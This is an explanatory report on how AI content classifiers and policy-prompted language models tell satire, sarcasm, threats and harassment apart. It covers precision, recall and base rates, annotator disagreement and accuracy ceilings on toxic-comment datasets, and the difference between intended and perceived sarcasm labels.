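# How Reliably AI Classifiers Separate Satire, Threats and Harassment in User-Generated Text

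## What the categories mean and how classifier errors are counted

A content classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category such as "threat" or "allowed", or scores it for that category. Social media platforms use classifiers on users' posts, schools on pupils' writing, and AI companies on conversations with chatbots. Many texts are easy to sort, but jokes, threats and abuse are harder to tell apart because people use the same words for all of them, and the difference often depends on who wrote the text, to whom and why.

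The sentence "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" can be a joke, sarcasm, satire, harassment or a threat, depending on the context. Two friends who plan to watch the last episode of a series together will both take it as a joke. It is sarcasm if the writer sends it to someone who is retelling a film the writer finds unbearable, because the writer is only pretending to care about the ending. It is satire if a parody account posing as a film studio posts it to mock the studio's secrecy. It is harassment if it is the fifteenth message of the night to a critic who has asked the sender to stop, and a threat if the sender has also posted the critic's home address.

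Platforms look for facts outside the text. X, formerly Twitter, wrote in *Our approach to policy development and enforcement philosophy* that it considers whether the user has broken its rules before and whether the target or a bystander filed the report. Because banter between friends can look offensive to a bystander, X sometimes waits for a report from the target before it acts. Human reviewers can also lack context. Moderation practitioners in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that even a solid policy can leave a reviewer unable to decide, because the review tool may not show the relevant context.

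### Four overlapping categories

Satire ridicules a target with exaggerated or invented content that its author does not expect readers to take literally. Sarcasm is saying roughly the opposite of what one means, often to mock. No keyword identifies it. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Yeah, right.", which can be sincere agreement or a dismissal.

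A threat is a statement that expresses an intention to harm someone. Platforms differ in how they handle the question of whether the speaker is serious. Under Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy, which applies to Facebook, a threat of violence can be a statement of intent, a call for action, an expression of hope or a conditional statement. The spoiler sentence is conditional, so it has the form of a threat, and Meta then tries to separate casual remarks from credible threats. X's *Violent Content* (2025) rules address the example more directly. They allow hyperbole between consenting friends and in talk about video games and sport, as well as satire that expresses a viewpoint and does not instigate violence. The legal meaning of "threat" is narrower.

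Harassment is abusive or unwanted conduct aimed at a person, and it often becomes visible only across several messages. In *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment*, written for Meta, Davis and Bhattacharyya (2021) list repeated unwanted contact and threats to publish someone's private information as forms of it. In their example, a greeting that contains a sexual insult may be harmless when one close friend posts it on another's page, but it can be harmful when it comes from a stranger or from several people at once. Meta bans the insult regardless of intent, so the classifier doesn't have to determine whether the people are friends, but some jokes between friends are removed.

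These categories describe different aspects of a post, so one post can fall under several. Satire and sarcasm concern how an author uses words, a threat concerns what the words announce, and harassment concerns what someone is doing to another person. Meta, for instance, removes pornographic cartoons of women in elected office even if the artist intended satire. YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* allow insults in scripted satire and stand-up comedy, but state that this exception does not permit harassing someone and then claiming to have been joking.

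A joke can also frighten the person it is about. YouTube treats "You better watch out, I'm coming for you" as a threat when the speaker is brandishing a weapon, and a viewer who does not know that the speaker is joking has good reason to be afraid. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) makes the general point that the same utterance can be harmless or harmful depending on who interprets it, with what expectations and in what setting. A dataset that allows only one label per post cannot record that a post is both satire and harassment.

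### Trained classifiers and policy prompts

The older of the two common ways to build a content classifier is to train it on labelled examples. A platform writes a policy, annotators apply it to thousands of texts, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its scores match the labels. For each new text the model outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator flags every text whose score reaches a chosen threshold. The model isn't given the policy, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It picks up whatever the texts labelled unsafe have in common. If the policy changes, the operator has to retrain the model, often on new labels, which are slow to make. Meta's policy teams typically need a couple of months to train expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with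 Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

The newer method is to give a general language model the written rules as a policy prompt, together with the text, and ask for a verdict. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), who work at Spotify, write in *Policy-as-Prompt* that moderators can change the rules by editing the prompt, without a new dataset. The prompt can also include facts about the author. The template that Liu and colleagues use at Meta includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts along with the post. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict and a probability, and the operator can again apply a threshold to the probability.

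That probability is usually close to 0 or 1 because the model has already reached a conclusion in its written reasoning, so moving the threshold changes little. Liu and colleagues found that running the model several times and averaging the results helped a little. Having the model give a first verdict, answer some narrower questions about the post and then make a final decision also helped. On one of their three tasks, this second method raised the share of violations caught from 5% to 59%, with the threshold set so that 90% of flagged posts really were violations.

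The weak point of policy prompts is their sensitivity to wording and formatting. Palla and colleagues collect evidence that replacing paragraphs with bullet points, or changing capitalisation and spacing, can alter a model's output. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small edits to a policy can change decisions about the same posts. The amount of policy detail in the prompt also matters. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which they had labelled by hand. When given only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts flagged.

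Which kind works better depends on the task. OpenAI promotes its policy-reading model as flexible, but concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat it and that running such a model on everything is slow and expensive. Internally, the company uses small trained classifiers to select content for closer review and sends only that content to the reasoning model. Training for one set of rules does not carry over well to another. Majumdar and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on Bluesky posts, and it did worse than the general model it was built from, even with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Meta had trained it to screen chatbot conversations, so this result is stronger evidence against using it off the shelf on social media than against trained classifiers in general.

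### Counting errors

A classifier can flag an innocent text, which is a false positive, or miss a violating one, which is a false negative. The table shows how a hypothetical classifier performs at three thresholds on 100 posts, 10 of which violate the rules.

| Threshold | Violating posts flagged (of 10) | Innocent posts flagged (of 90) | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
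| 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 14 posts, 8 of which violate the rules. Precision is the share of flagged posts that violate the rules, here 8/14 or 0.57. Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier flags, here 8/10. The false positive rate is the share of posts that don't violate the rules but are flagged anyway, here 6/90. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is 92%, but a program that never flags anything would score 90%.

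F1 combines precision P and recall R into their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier needs both to be high to get a high F1. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 for Bluesky's own moderation system, which means that everything it flagged was a violation but it missed 88% of the violations. The ordinary average of the two is 0.56, but the F1 is 0.22. The best language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 with the full policy in its prompt, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, for an F1 of 0.60. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts violated the rules, so a difference of a few posts would change these figures considerably.

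In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts missed violations from five to one but raises false alarms from one to 20. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because some innocent posts score higher than some violating ones.

ROC AUC measures that overlap without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random violating text above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The table has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one violating and one innocent post. If posts between the same two thresholds are treated as tied and each tie counts as half, the violating post scores higher in 819 pairs, for an AUC of 0.91. The same classifier is wrong about 6 of the 14 posts it flags at the threshold that gives its best F1.

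In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would need much more confidence before taking content down, and called this a tradeoff that would "catch less bad stuff". Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By the end of March, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. These figures don't isolate the effect of the higher thresholds, because Meta also switched off some systems and added layers of review in the same months, and it blamed the rise on a spike in violating posts in March. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also counts only harassment that can be identified without a deeper understanding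 of context, so any extra misses among ambiguous posts would not show up.

### Why precision depends on the base rate

A category's base rate is the share of all texts that belong to it. Platforms often publish a related measure, prevalence, which *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) defines as the fraction of views, rather than posts, that go to violating content. Both numbers are usually small, and they have a large effect on precision.

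Call the recall r, the false positive rate f and the base rate b. Out of all texts, a share b violates the rules, and the classifier flags a share r of those, which makes rb correct flags. The remaining 1 − b are innocent, and it flags a share f of them, which makes f(1 − b) false alarms. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

For the middle row of the table, where r = 0.8, f = 6/90 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.06) = 0.57, as before. If b falls while r and f stay the same, the number of correct flags falls but the number of false alarms does not.

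Precision therefore depends on the mix of posts used to measure it. Majumdar and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 with the same prompt on two sets of posts. Its precision was 0.88 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 83.7% of which were real violations, and 0.55 on random posts, 2.7% of which were violations. Solving the formula for f shows that the model flagged roughly 68% of the innocent posts in the moderated set, against about 1.5% in the random set, even though its precision was higher on the moderated set. That set contained so few innocent posts that wrongly flagging most of them barely lowered the precision.

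The same arithmetic lets a platform truthfully quote two very different error rates. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that about one in ten removals that quarter was a mistake, while Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The first rate is one minus precision. The second is close to a false positive rate, since nearly all posts break no rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that precision had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. None of these figures includes the violating posts that stayed up.

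### Missing facts and disputed answers

All these measures are based on the assumption that there is a list of correct answers and that the classifier could in principle work them out from its input. Interpreting any reported score therefore requires knowing whether the text contains the information needed to classify it and whether people agree on the right answer.

Classifiers often lack the information they need. Davis and Bhattacharyya wrote that Meta's systems can find it hard to tell bullying from a light-hearted joke "without knowing the people involved". Adding context to the prompt helps only with facts the platform holds, and a follower count does not show whether two people are friends. Test sets can also leave out context that the platform does hold. Majumdar and colleagues judged each Bluesky post without its thread, which they say is a particular problem for the label "rude"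 because whether a reply is rude may depend on what came before it.

Annotators agree more on some posts than on others. Two of the researchers labelled every Bluesky post independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which is high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then took moderated posts on which two language models had given different verdicts and independently judged which model had decided better. Their kappa on this task was 0.27. Where one model had labelled a post "rude" and the other "safe", the researchers preferred the same decision in only 40% of cases. High average agreement can thus hide weak agreement on the posts that are hard to classify. When annotators disagree about a post, any verdict contradicts some of them. This creates an accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy that even the best possible classifier could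 reach against their labels.

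## Toxic-comment datasets: how much accuracy annotator disagreement allows

Toxic comments are a good test of how much annotator disagreement limits accuracy because two large public datasets keep each annotator's vote as well as a final label. One contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the other from news sites. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, worked on both. It used labels of this kind to train its Perspective API, for years the standard tool for scoring abusive text.

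### How crowds labelled the comments

For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon collected 63 million comments posted between 2004 and 2015 on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss each page, and paid Crowdflower annotators to label 115,737 of them. Only about 1% of randomly chosen comments were attacks, which is too few to train a classifier on, so two thirds of the labelled comments came from users blocked for personal attacks and dated from around the time of the block. Of these, 17% were attacks.

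Annotators had to decide whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment. The researchers had tried several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. They screened annotators with ten test questions, hid more among the real work, and dropped the roughly 2% of annotators whose accuracy fell below 70%. At least ten annotators judged each comment, and it counted as an attack if most of them called it one. The same project produced datasets for aggression and toxicity, again with about ten annotators per comment. All three datasets include the annotators' gender, age and education, which *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) uses to compare groups.

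Civil Comments is larger, with around 2 million comments that readers left on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). Three to ten raters judged most comments, but thousands judged a few, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Jigsaw assigned more raters to the comments that looked most uncertain. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw (2019) define a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation, and they call this judgement inherently subjective.

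Civil Comments gives the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Researchers often convert that share into a yes-or-no majority label, which makes a comment that six of ten raters found toxic look the same as one that all ten did. Wulczyn and colleagues tested the effect of this conversion on the Wikipedia data by training the same classifiers once on majority labels and once on shares of votes. Training on shares made the classifiers better at predicting both the shares and the majority label. For the best design, the ROC AUC for predicting the majority label was 0.966 after training on shares and 0.959 after training on majority labels.

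### Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. A client such as a newspaper's comment system sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective also scores narrower attributes such as insult and threat, though threats are rare in the data. Conversation AI, the research project behind the service, described its first model as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that use or study it.

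A Perspective score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of people would object to a comment. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw scales the scores against a collection in which half the comments are toxic, a far higher share than on any ordinary site. The score is easy to misread because Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* describes Perspective as predicting how others are likely to perceive a comment. VentureBeat explained the idea behind Civil Comments similarly, saying that a system might predict 70% if seven of ten raters call a comment toxic.

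The labels also differ from the public definition. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment much as Borkan and colleagues do, as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotators' instructions required only one of these two conditions, so an annotator could call a comment toxic for being rude without thinking it likely to drive anyone away.

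Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Other researchers had used Perspective's scores as the correct answers in new datasets. A classifier that does well on such a dataset agrees with Perspective, which is weak evidence that it agrees with people.

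Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with migration. Some users have already moved to general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the forum-software maker Discourse points users of its Perspective plugin to a language-model feature that each community can adapt to its own rules. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study it.

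### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when one label is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "not an attack" will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let A be the share of texts on which the two agree, and let C be the share on which they would agree by chance if each handed out labels at random at their usual rate. Then

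kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

In a small test for *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two annotators looked for personal attacks in 100 comments. They agreed on 96, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.69. These figures would result if each annotator marked seven comments as attacks, with five in common. Chance agreement would then be 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87, and kappa would be (0.96 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.69. In that case, 91 of the 96 agreements would be on comments that neither annotator marked as an attack.

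Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even when different people label different comments, as on Crowdflower. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.45 on the Wikipedia comments, so annotators disagreed 55% as often as they would by chance. The majority label was "attack" for 11.7% of comments. If about the same share of individual votes were for "attack", two votes would differ on 21% of comments by chance. The real votes would then have differed on about 11% and agreed on about 89%, despite the low alpha.

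Agreement on toxicity is still low. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people per language label Reddit comments in six languages, and showed them the thread around each comment. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, averaged 0.42 and ranged from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish. Agreement was lower because the researchers had used a language model to select threads that probably contained toxicity, which left fewer easy comments. They also asked whether a comment might be perceived as toxic, which is vaguer than asking whether it is and lowered agreement further.

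### The accuracy ceiling

The highest accuracy a classifier can reach depends on how people divide on each comment, so neither coefficient is enough to calculate it. If a share p of people would call a comment toxic, the answer "toxic" matches a randomly chosen person's label with probability p, and "not toxic" matches it with probability 1 − p. The classifier does best by giving the more popular answer, which matches with probability max(p, 1 − p). The average of this probability over all comments is the accuracy ceiling against one person. More training data or a larger model cannot raise this ceiling. A classifier could exceed it only with information about who is judging, because otherwise it has to give the same answer no matter whose label it is tested against.

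Take 100 comments. People are unanimous on 60 of them, split 80/20 on another 20, and split 60/40 on the last 20.

| Comments | How people split | Two random people agree | Best classifier matches one person | Best classifier matches the majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100/0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 80/20 | 68% | 80% | 90% |
| 20 | 60/40 | 52% | 60% | 65% |
| All 100 | | 84% | 88% | 91% |

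Two people agree on an 80/20 comment 68% of the time, either because both hold the popular view (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or because both hold the unpopular one (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The classifier always gives the popular answer, so it matches one person 80% of the time. In the last column, the label is the majority vote of three people. The majority is the popular answer about 90% of the time, when all three hold that view (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). Voting cancels some of the unpopular opinions, so the label is easier to predict.

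With nine people per comment, the ceiling in this example rises further to 94%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows, even though the classifier and the comments stay the same. Forty per cent of people still reject the classifier's answer on each of the last 20 comments, but the score no longer reflects that disagreement.

The example also shows how a classifier can beat human agreement without judging better. Against one person's labels, the classifier scores 88% and another person would score 84%. Against the majority of three people, the classifier scores 91% and a fourth person would score 85%. The classifier gets this advantage by predicting the most common answer. If most readers take a sarcastic remark literally, the scoring counts a classifier that does the same as correct and the one reader who understood the author as wrong.

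Wulczyn and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on 8,000 Wikipedia comments, each with 20 labels. They took the majority answer from ten of the labels and measured how well the other annotators, or the classifier, predicted it. One annotator reached an ROC AUC of 0.885, three pooled annotators reached 0.955, and the classifier reached 0.972, about the same as five pooled annotators. The comparison favors the classifier over a single annotator because an annotator can answer only yes or no, which leaves many comments tied, while the classifier gives each comment its own score. At the threshold the researchers chose for studying the whole of Wikipedia, 37% of the comments the classifier flagged were not attacks by the majority label, despite its high AUC.

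Annotator disagreement also sets a low ceiling on accuracy in real datasets. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) give the average share of annotators who chose the majority answer in three datasets. It was 83% for whether a post is offensive, 76% for whether a reply is sarcastic, and 75% for whether an emotion is positive or negative. These figures estimate the highest accuracy a classifier could reach when scored against a single annotator's labels. They are somewhat too high because each text had only three to six annotators. Even if the public were split exactly in half on a text, an average of 69% of a group of five annotators would agree with the group's majority. The best models that Lu and colleagues trained reached 86% accuracy on sarcasm, which is above 76% because they were scored against majority labels.

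### Removing noise before scoring

Some disagreement is only carelessness, and an accuracy ceiling that treats every slip as an opinion will be too low. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Stanford and Apple, proposes a way to separate carelessness from opinion. It defines an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same comment many times without remembering earlier answers. Any other answer from that person counts as noise.

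Their method first estimates how often annotators depart from their primary label. Call that probability f. If an annotator labels the same comment twice, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-contradiction is r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

r can be measured in Civil Comments because the dataset contains about 100,000 repeated labels. Few comments have enough repeats to analyze individually, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how evenly annotators had split. When 55% to 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, individual annotators contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives f = 0.176.

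The next step is to remove the noise from the votes. If p is the observed share of "toxic" votes and q is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", then p = (1 − f)q + f(1 − q), and therefore

q = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic, q is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or 65%, so the correction changes a 60/40 split to 65/35. If the minority share is smaller than f, the method treats all of it as noise and the comment as unanimous.

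Finally, the researchers draw ten labels for each comment at random from the corrected split and score the classifier against each label. On the 65/35 comment, a classifier that outputs "toxic" matches about six or seven of the ten labels.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to an oracle, a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority answer. It would score a perfect 1.0 on the usual test, but against individual opinions on Civil Comments its ROC AUC was 0.73, its precision 0.77 and its recall 0.49. The recall means that the oracle contradicts about half of all individual "toxic" opinions, because most people find those comments acceptable.

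In their summary, they report that the correction takes performance on the task from 0.95 to 0.73, but 0.95 is the ordinary score of the best published model and 0.73 is the corrected score of the oracle. To compare ordinary and corrected scores for the same classifier, they ran one real model, built on a popular design from a public Jigsaw competition. The correction lowered its ROC AUC from 0.973 to 0.726 and its recall from 0.83 to 0.50.

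The 0.73 ceiling is probably too low. Gordon and colleagues checked the method on comments that the same person had labelled at least three times, where the most frequent answer shows the primary label directly. The correction moved the oracle's ROC AUC only about 36% of the way to the right value, so much of the noise remained. A second way of estimating noise, which predicts each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators, gave 0.81. The oracle also outputs only yes or no. A classifier that gave disputed comments middling scores would rank them between the clear cases, so it could beat the oracle on ROC AUC, though not on accuracy.

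Even 0.81 is far below 1.0. The same method barely changed the results on a task where people do agree. An oracle that picks the intended meaning of an ambiguous word kept 99.7% accuracy, whereas one that rates the credibility of climate articles fell to 63%. The 2021 competition model is long out of date, but the labels set the ceiling on accuracy, so a stronger model trained today would face the same ceiling on the same data.

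### Why annotators disagree

Slips cause some of the disagreement, and the Civil Comments results give a rough idea of how much. The oracle's ROC AUC was 0.70 without correction for noise. Removing noise raised it to 0.73 or 0.81, depending on the estimate, which closes between an eighth and a third of the gap to a perfect score. The check on repeated labels suggests the true share is nearer the upper figure or above it. Annotators who contradict themselves have not always slipped, since a person who is torn about a comment may honestly answer differently on different days.

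Ambiguous text also causes annotators to disagree. *ToxiREX*'s annotators described what each toxic comment implied, including whom it was about and whether it attributed a situation, a quality or a behaviour to them. For 47 English comments, they then sorted every difference between their answers into one of five kinds: an error, compatible answers that are all correct, a consequence of an earlier difference, a subjective difference between defensible readings, or a contradiction they could not resolve.

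Many of the differing answers were compatible. For example, one comment listed acts of police violence at a protest in Belgium. One annotator recorded that the police had behaved badly compared with the protesters, and the other two recorded only that the police had behaved badly. All annotators had given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the trait. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every trait. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, and pure contradictions made up at most 9%.

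This is a small sample, and Schouten and colleagues chose only comments that all three annotators already considered toxic. The analysis therefore shows that people can agree that a comment is toxic and differ about what it implies, but not how many disagreements about toxicity itself would be resolved if annotators reconsidered them. The annotators could also see each other's answers while they sorted, which makes it easy to accept a colleague's interpretation.

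Unclear rules are a third cause of disagreement. An annotator who follows Perspective's public definition will not label a rude comment toxic if it wouldn't make anyone leave the discussion, but one who follows the instructions for annotators may. Neither has made a mistake, and clearer instructions could lead them to agree.

Annotators with different views would still disagree even with perfect instructions and careful work. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group in neither category, all in the United States. The three groups labelled the same comments from the Civil Comments dataset, many of which mentioned those identities. Every rater had scored at least 75% on a screening test, yet the raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on their labels for identity-related content.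 Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about random comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ people, young adults and people who had suffered harassment were more likely to call a comment toxic.

Such differences make a majority label depend on who is on the panel. If one person in ten belongs to a group that a comment insults, and only members of that group recognise the insult, most panels of ten will label the comment harmless, and a classifier that agrees with them will be marked correct. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this weakness because it gives every annotator one vote. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that the usual practice of minimising disagreement assumes a single truth where there may be several plausible answers. *We Need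 to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) similarly warns that removing disagreement from a dataset is likely to hide how complex the task is.

### Whether one written policy removes the problem

A platform could reply that it judges posts against one written policy, not by what people find toxic, and that a post either breaks the policy or does not. On this view, if two reviewers disagree, at least one has misapplied the policy, and enough reviewer training should raise the accuracy ceiling to 100%.

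Written labelling rules may improve agreement. The two researchers who labelled Bluesky posts for Majumdar and colleagues followed a written policy and reached a kappa of 0.81, well above the 0.45 of the Wikipedia crowd, although the two coefficients and the two sets of posts are not strictly comparable. A rule can also remove the need to judge intent, as Meta's ban on certain sexual insults does.

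Training and rules have not removed disagreement, however. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum whose expert moderators reached a kappa of only 0.46 and disagreed on 29% of the removed posts. In another study they cite, giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement. *ToxiREX* used experts for English and Dutch and trained students for the other four languages, but the experts' kappas for toxicity, 0.35 and 0.32, were no higher than the students'. Even for Majumdar's two researchers, kappa fell to 0.27 on disputed posts.

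A policy can define what is forbidden more easily than it can settle what a post means. X's rules allow violent hyperbole between consenting friends, but two reviewers who know that rule well can still disagree about whether "I'll kill you" was hyperbole or whether the other person had consented.

An accuracy ceiling measured on crowd annotators is a poor guide to the ceiling for a platform with trained staff. The platform has to measure its own by giving the same posts to several reviewers independently, and to the same reviewer twice. If a senior reviewer makes the final decision, the platform can define that decision as correct, and the ceiling then depends on how consistent that reviewer is.

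### Predicting the spread of answers

A model can predict how annotators will split instead of predicting one label. Wulczyn and colleagues did this in 2016 by training on vote shares, and *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) lists later work in which keeping annotators' separate labels improved accuracy and revealed minority opinions. Lu and colleagues have now applied the idea to language models by training two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen-3 and Llama 3.1, on the datasets for offensiveness, sarcasm and emotion. Each model gives a label, a reason, and a confidence between 0.5 and 1 that should equal the share of people who would choose that label.

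In the first of two training phases, the model imitates example answers. Texts that annotators agreed on count more towards learning the label, while texts they disagreed on count more towards learning to explain what makes the case doubtful. In the second phase, the model writes several answers to each text, and training reinforces those whose reasons are sound and whose confidence is close to the split among annotators.

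After ordinary training on majority labels, Qwen-3's estimates of the human split were off by an average of 22 percentage points on sarcasm and 20 on offensiveness. It tended to be almost certain even where people were divided. The new method cut the errors to 15 and 16 points and raised accuracy against the majority label by one to two points.

The remaining error is hard to interpret because five annotators give only a rough estimate of what people in general think. Their split can change only in steps of 20 points. If exactly 80% of people find a post offensive, a model that predicts 80% will still differ from the annotators' split by 13 points on average. The small panels may therefore account for part of the 16-point error on the offensiveness data.

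The skill transfers poorly to other tasks. Lu and colleagues trained a model on emotion and tested it on sarcasm, where it was off by 30 points and got 56% of the labels right. Labeling every reply "not sarcastic" would have been more accurate, since three quarters of the replies in the sarcasm dataset are not sarcastic.

Gordon and colleagues raise a different difficulty. A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and if 60% of people find the post toxic, either decision will seem wrong to many people, however well a model predicted the split. The prediction is still useful, since a platform can send posts with a predicted 60/40 split to human reviewers and automatically remove only posts that it predicts nearly everyone would find toxic.

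## Sarcasm benchmarks: the author's intent against the reader's guess

The author of a comment usually knows whether it was sarcastic, whereas no single person can settle whether it is toxic. Some sarcasm datasets use the intended label, which is what the author says they meant, and others use the perceived label, which is what a reader takes the text to mean. Two classifiers with the same score may therefore have learned different things.

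### Three ways to label sarcasm

Many Reddit users end a sarcastic comment with the marker "/s". In *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017) used this marker to identify 1.3 million sarcastic comments among 533 million from 2009 to 2017. They count every comment without the marker as sincere. A classifier tested on this data is therefore scored on how well it predicts whether the author typed "/s".

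The "/s" marker is reliable where it appears. In a check of 500 marked comments, only 1% used it for something else. Its absence is weaker evidence of sincerity, because some authors don't know the convention and others think their sarcasm is obvious. Khodak and colleagues therefore kept only comments by authors who had already used the marker, and dropped replies to sarcastic comments, since people often answer sarcasm with unmarked sarcasm. Even so, 2% of 500 unmarked comments were clearly sarcastic. Marked comments make up 0.25% of the corpus, so unmarked sarcasm outnumbers marked sarcasm by about eight to one. The 2% comes from ten comments, but even at half that rate, most of the sarcasm would be labelled as sincere.

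To reduce this problem, the researchers also built a test in which a classifier sees two replies to the same comment and picks the one marked as sarcastic. A simple classifier based on word pairs got 75.8% right. Five people averaged 81.6% individually, and their majority vote was right 92.0% of the time. They could see the whole conversation, but according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, many of the Reddit examples make sense only with the image or article under discussion. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* kept only examples with at least 100 characters and a reply, which left 679 of 64,666.

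A more direct method is to ask authors what they meant. For *iSarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, all at least 48 hours old. The users also explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it sincerely. After a linguist removed tweets with unclear explanations, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets remained. None contained a hashtag such as #sarcasm, so a dataset collected by hashtag would have missed them all. Classifiers are scored against the author's own account, though the users chose which tweets to submit and may have picked unusual ones.

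The remaining method is to ask outsiders whether a text is sarcastic. In Sarcasm Corpus V2, a collection of 9,386 posts from debate sites, nine annotators judged each post and agreed about 80% of the time. The correct label in such data is the one most annotators chose, even if the author meant something else.

### How often readers misjudge the author

To measure the difference between the two labels, Oprea and Magdy had three readers judge each tweet in their test set. The readers were all from the same country and of the same gender, to limit cultural variation. The table compares the readers' majority verdict with the author's label.

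| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%), and 50 of the 111 tweets they called sarcastic (45%) were sincere. Their F1 against the authors' labels was 0.616. They agreed with the authors on 83% of all tweets, but someone who called every tweet sincere would have agreed on 81%. The readers also disagreed with one another, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39. They didn't know the authors, so friends would probably have done better.

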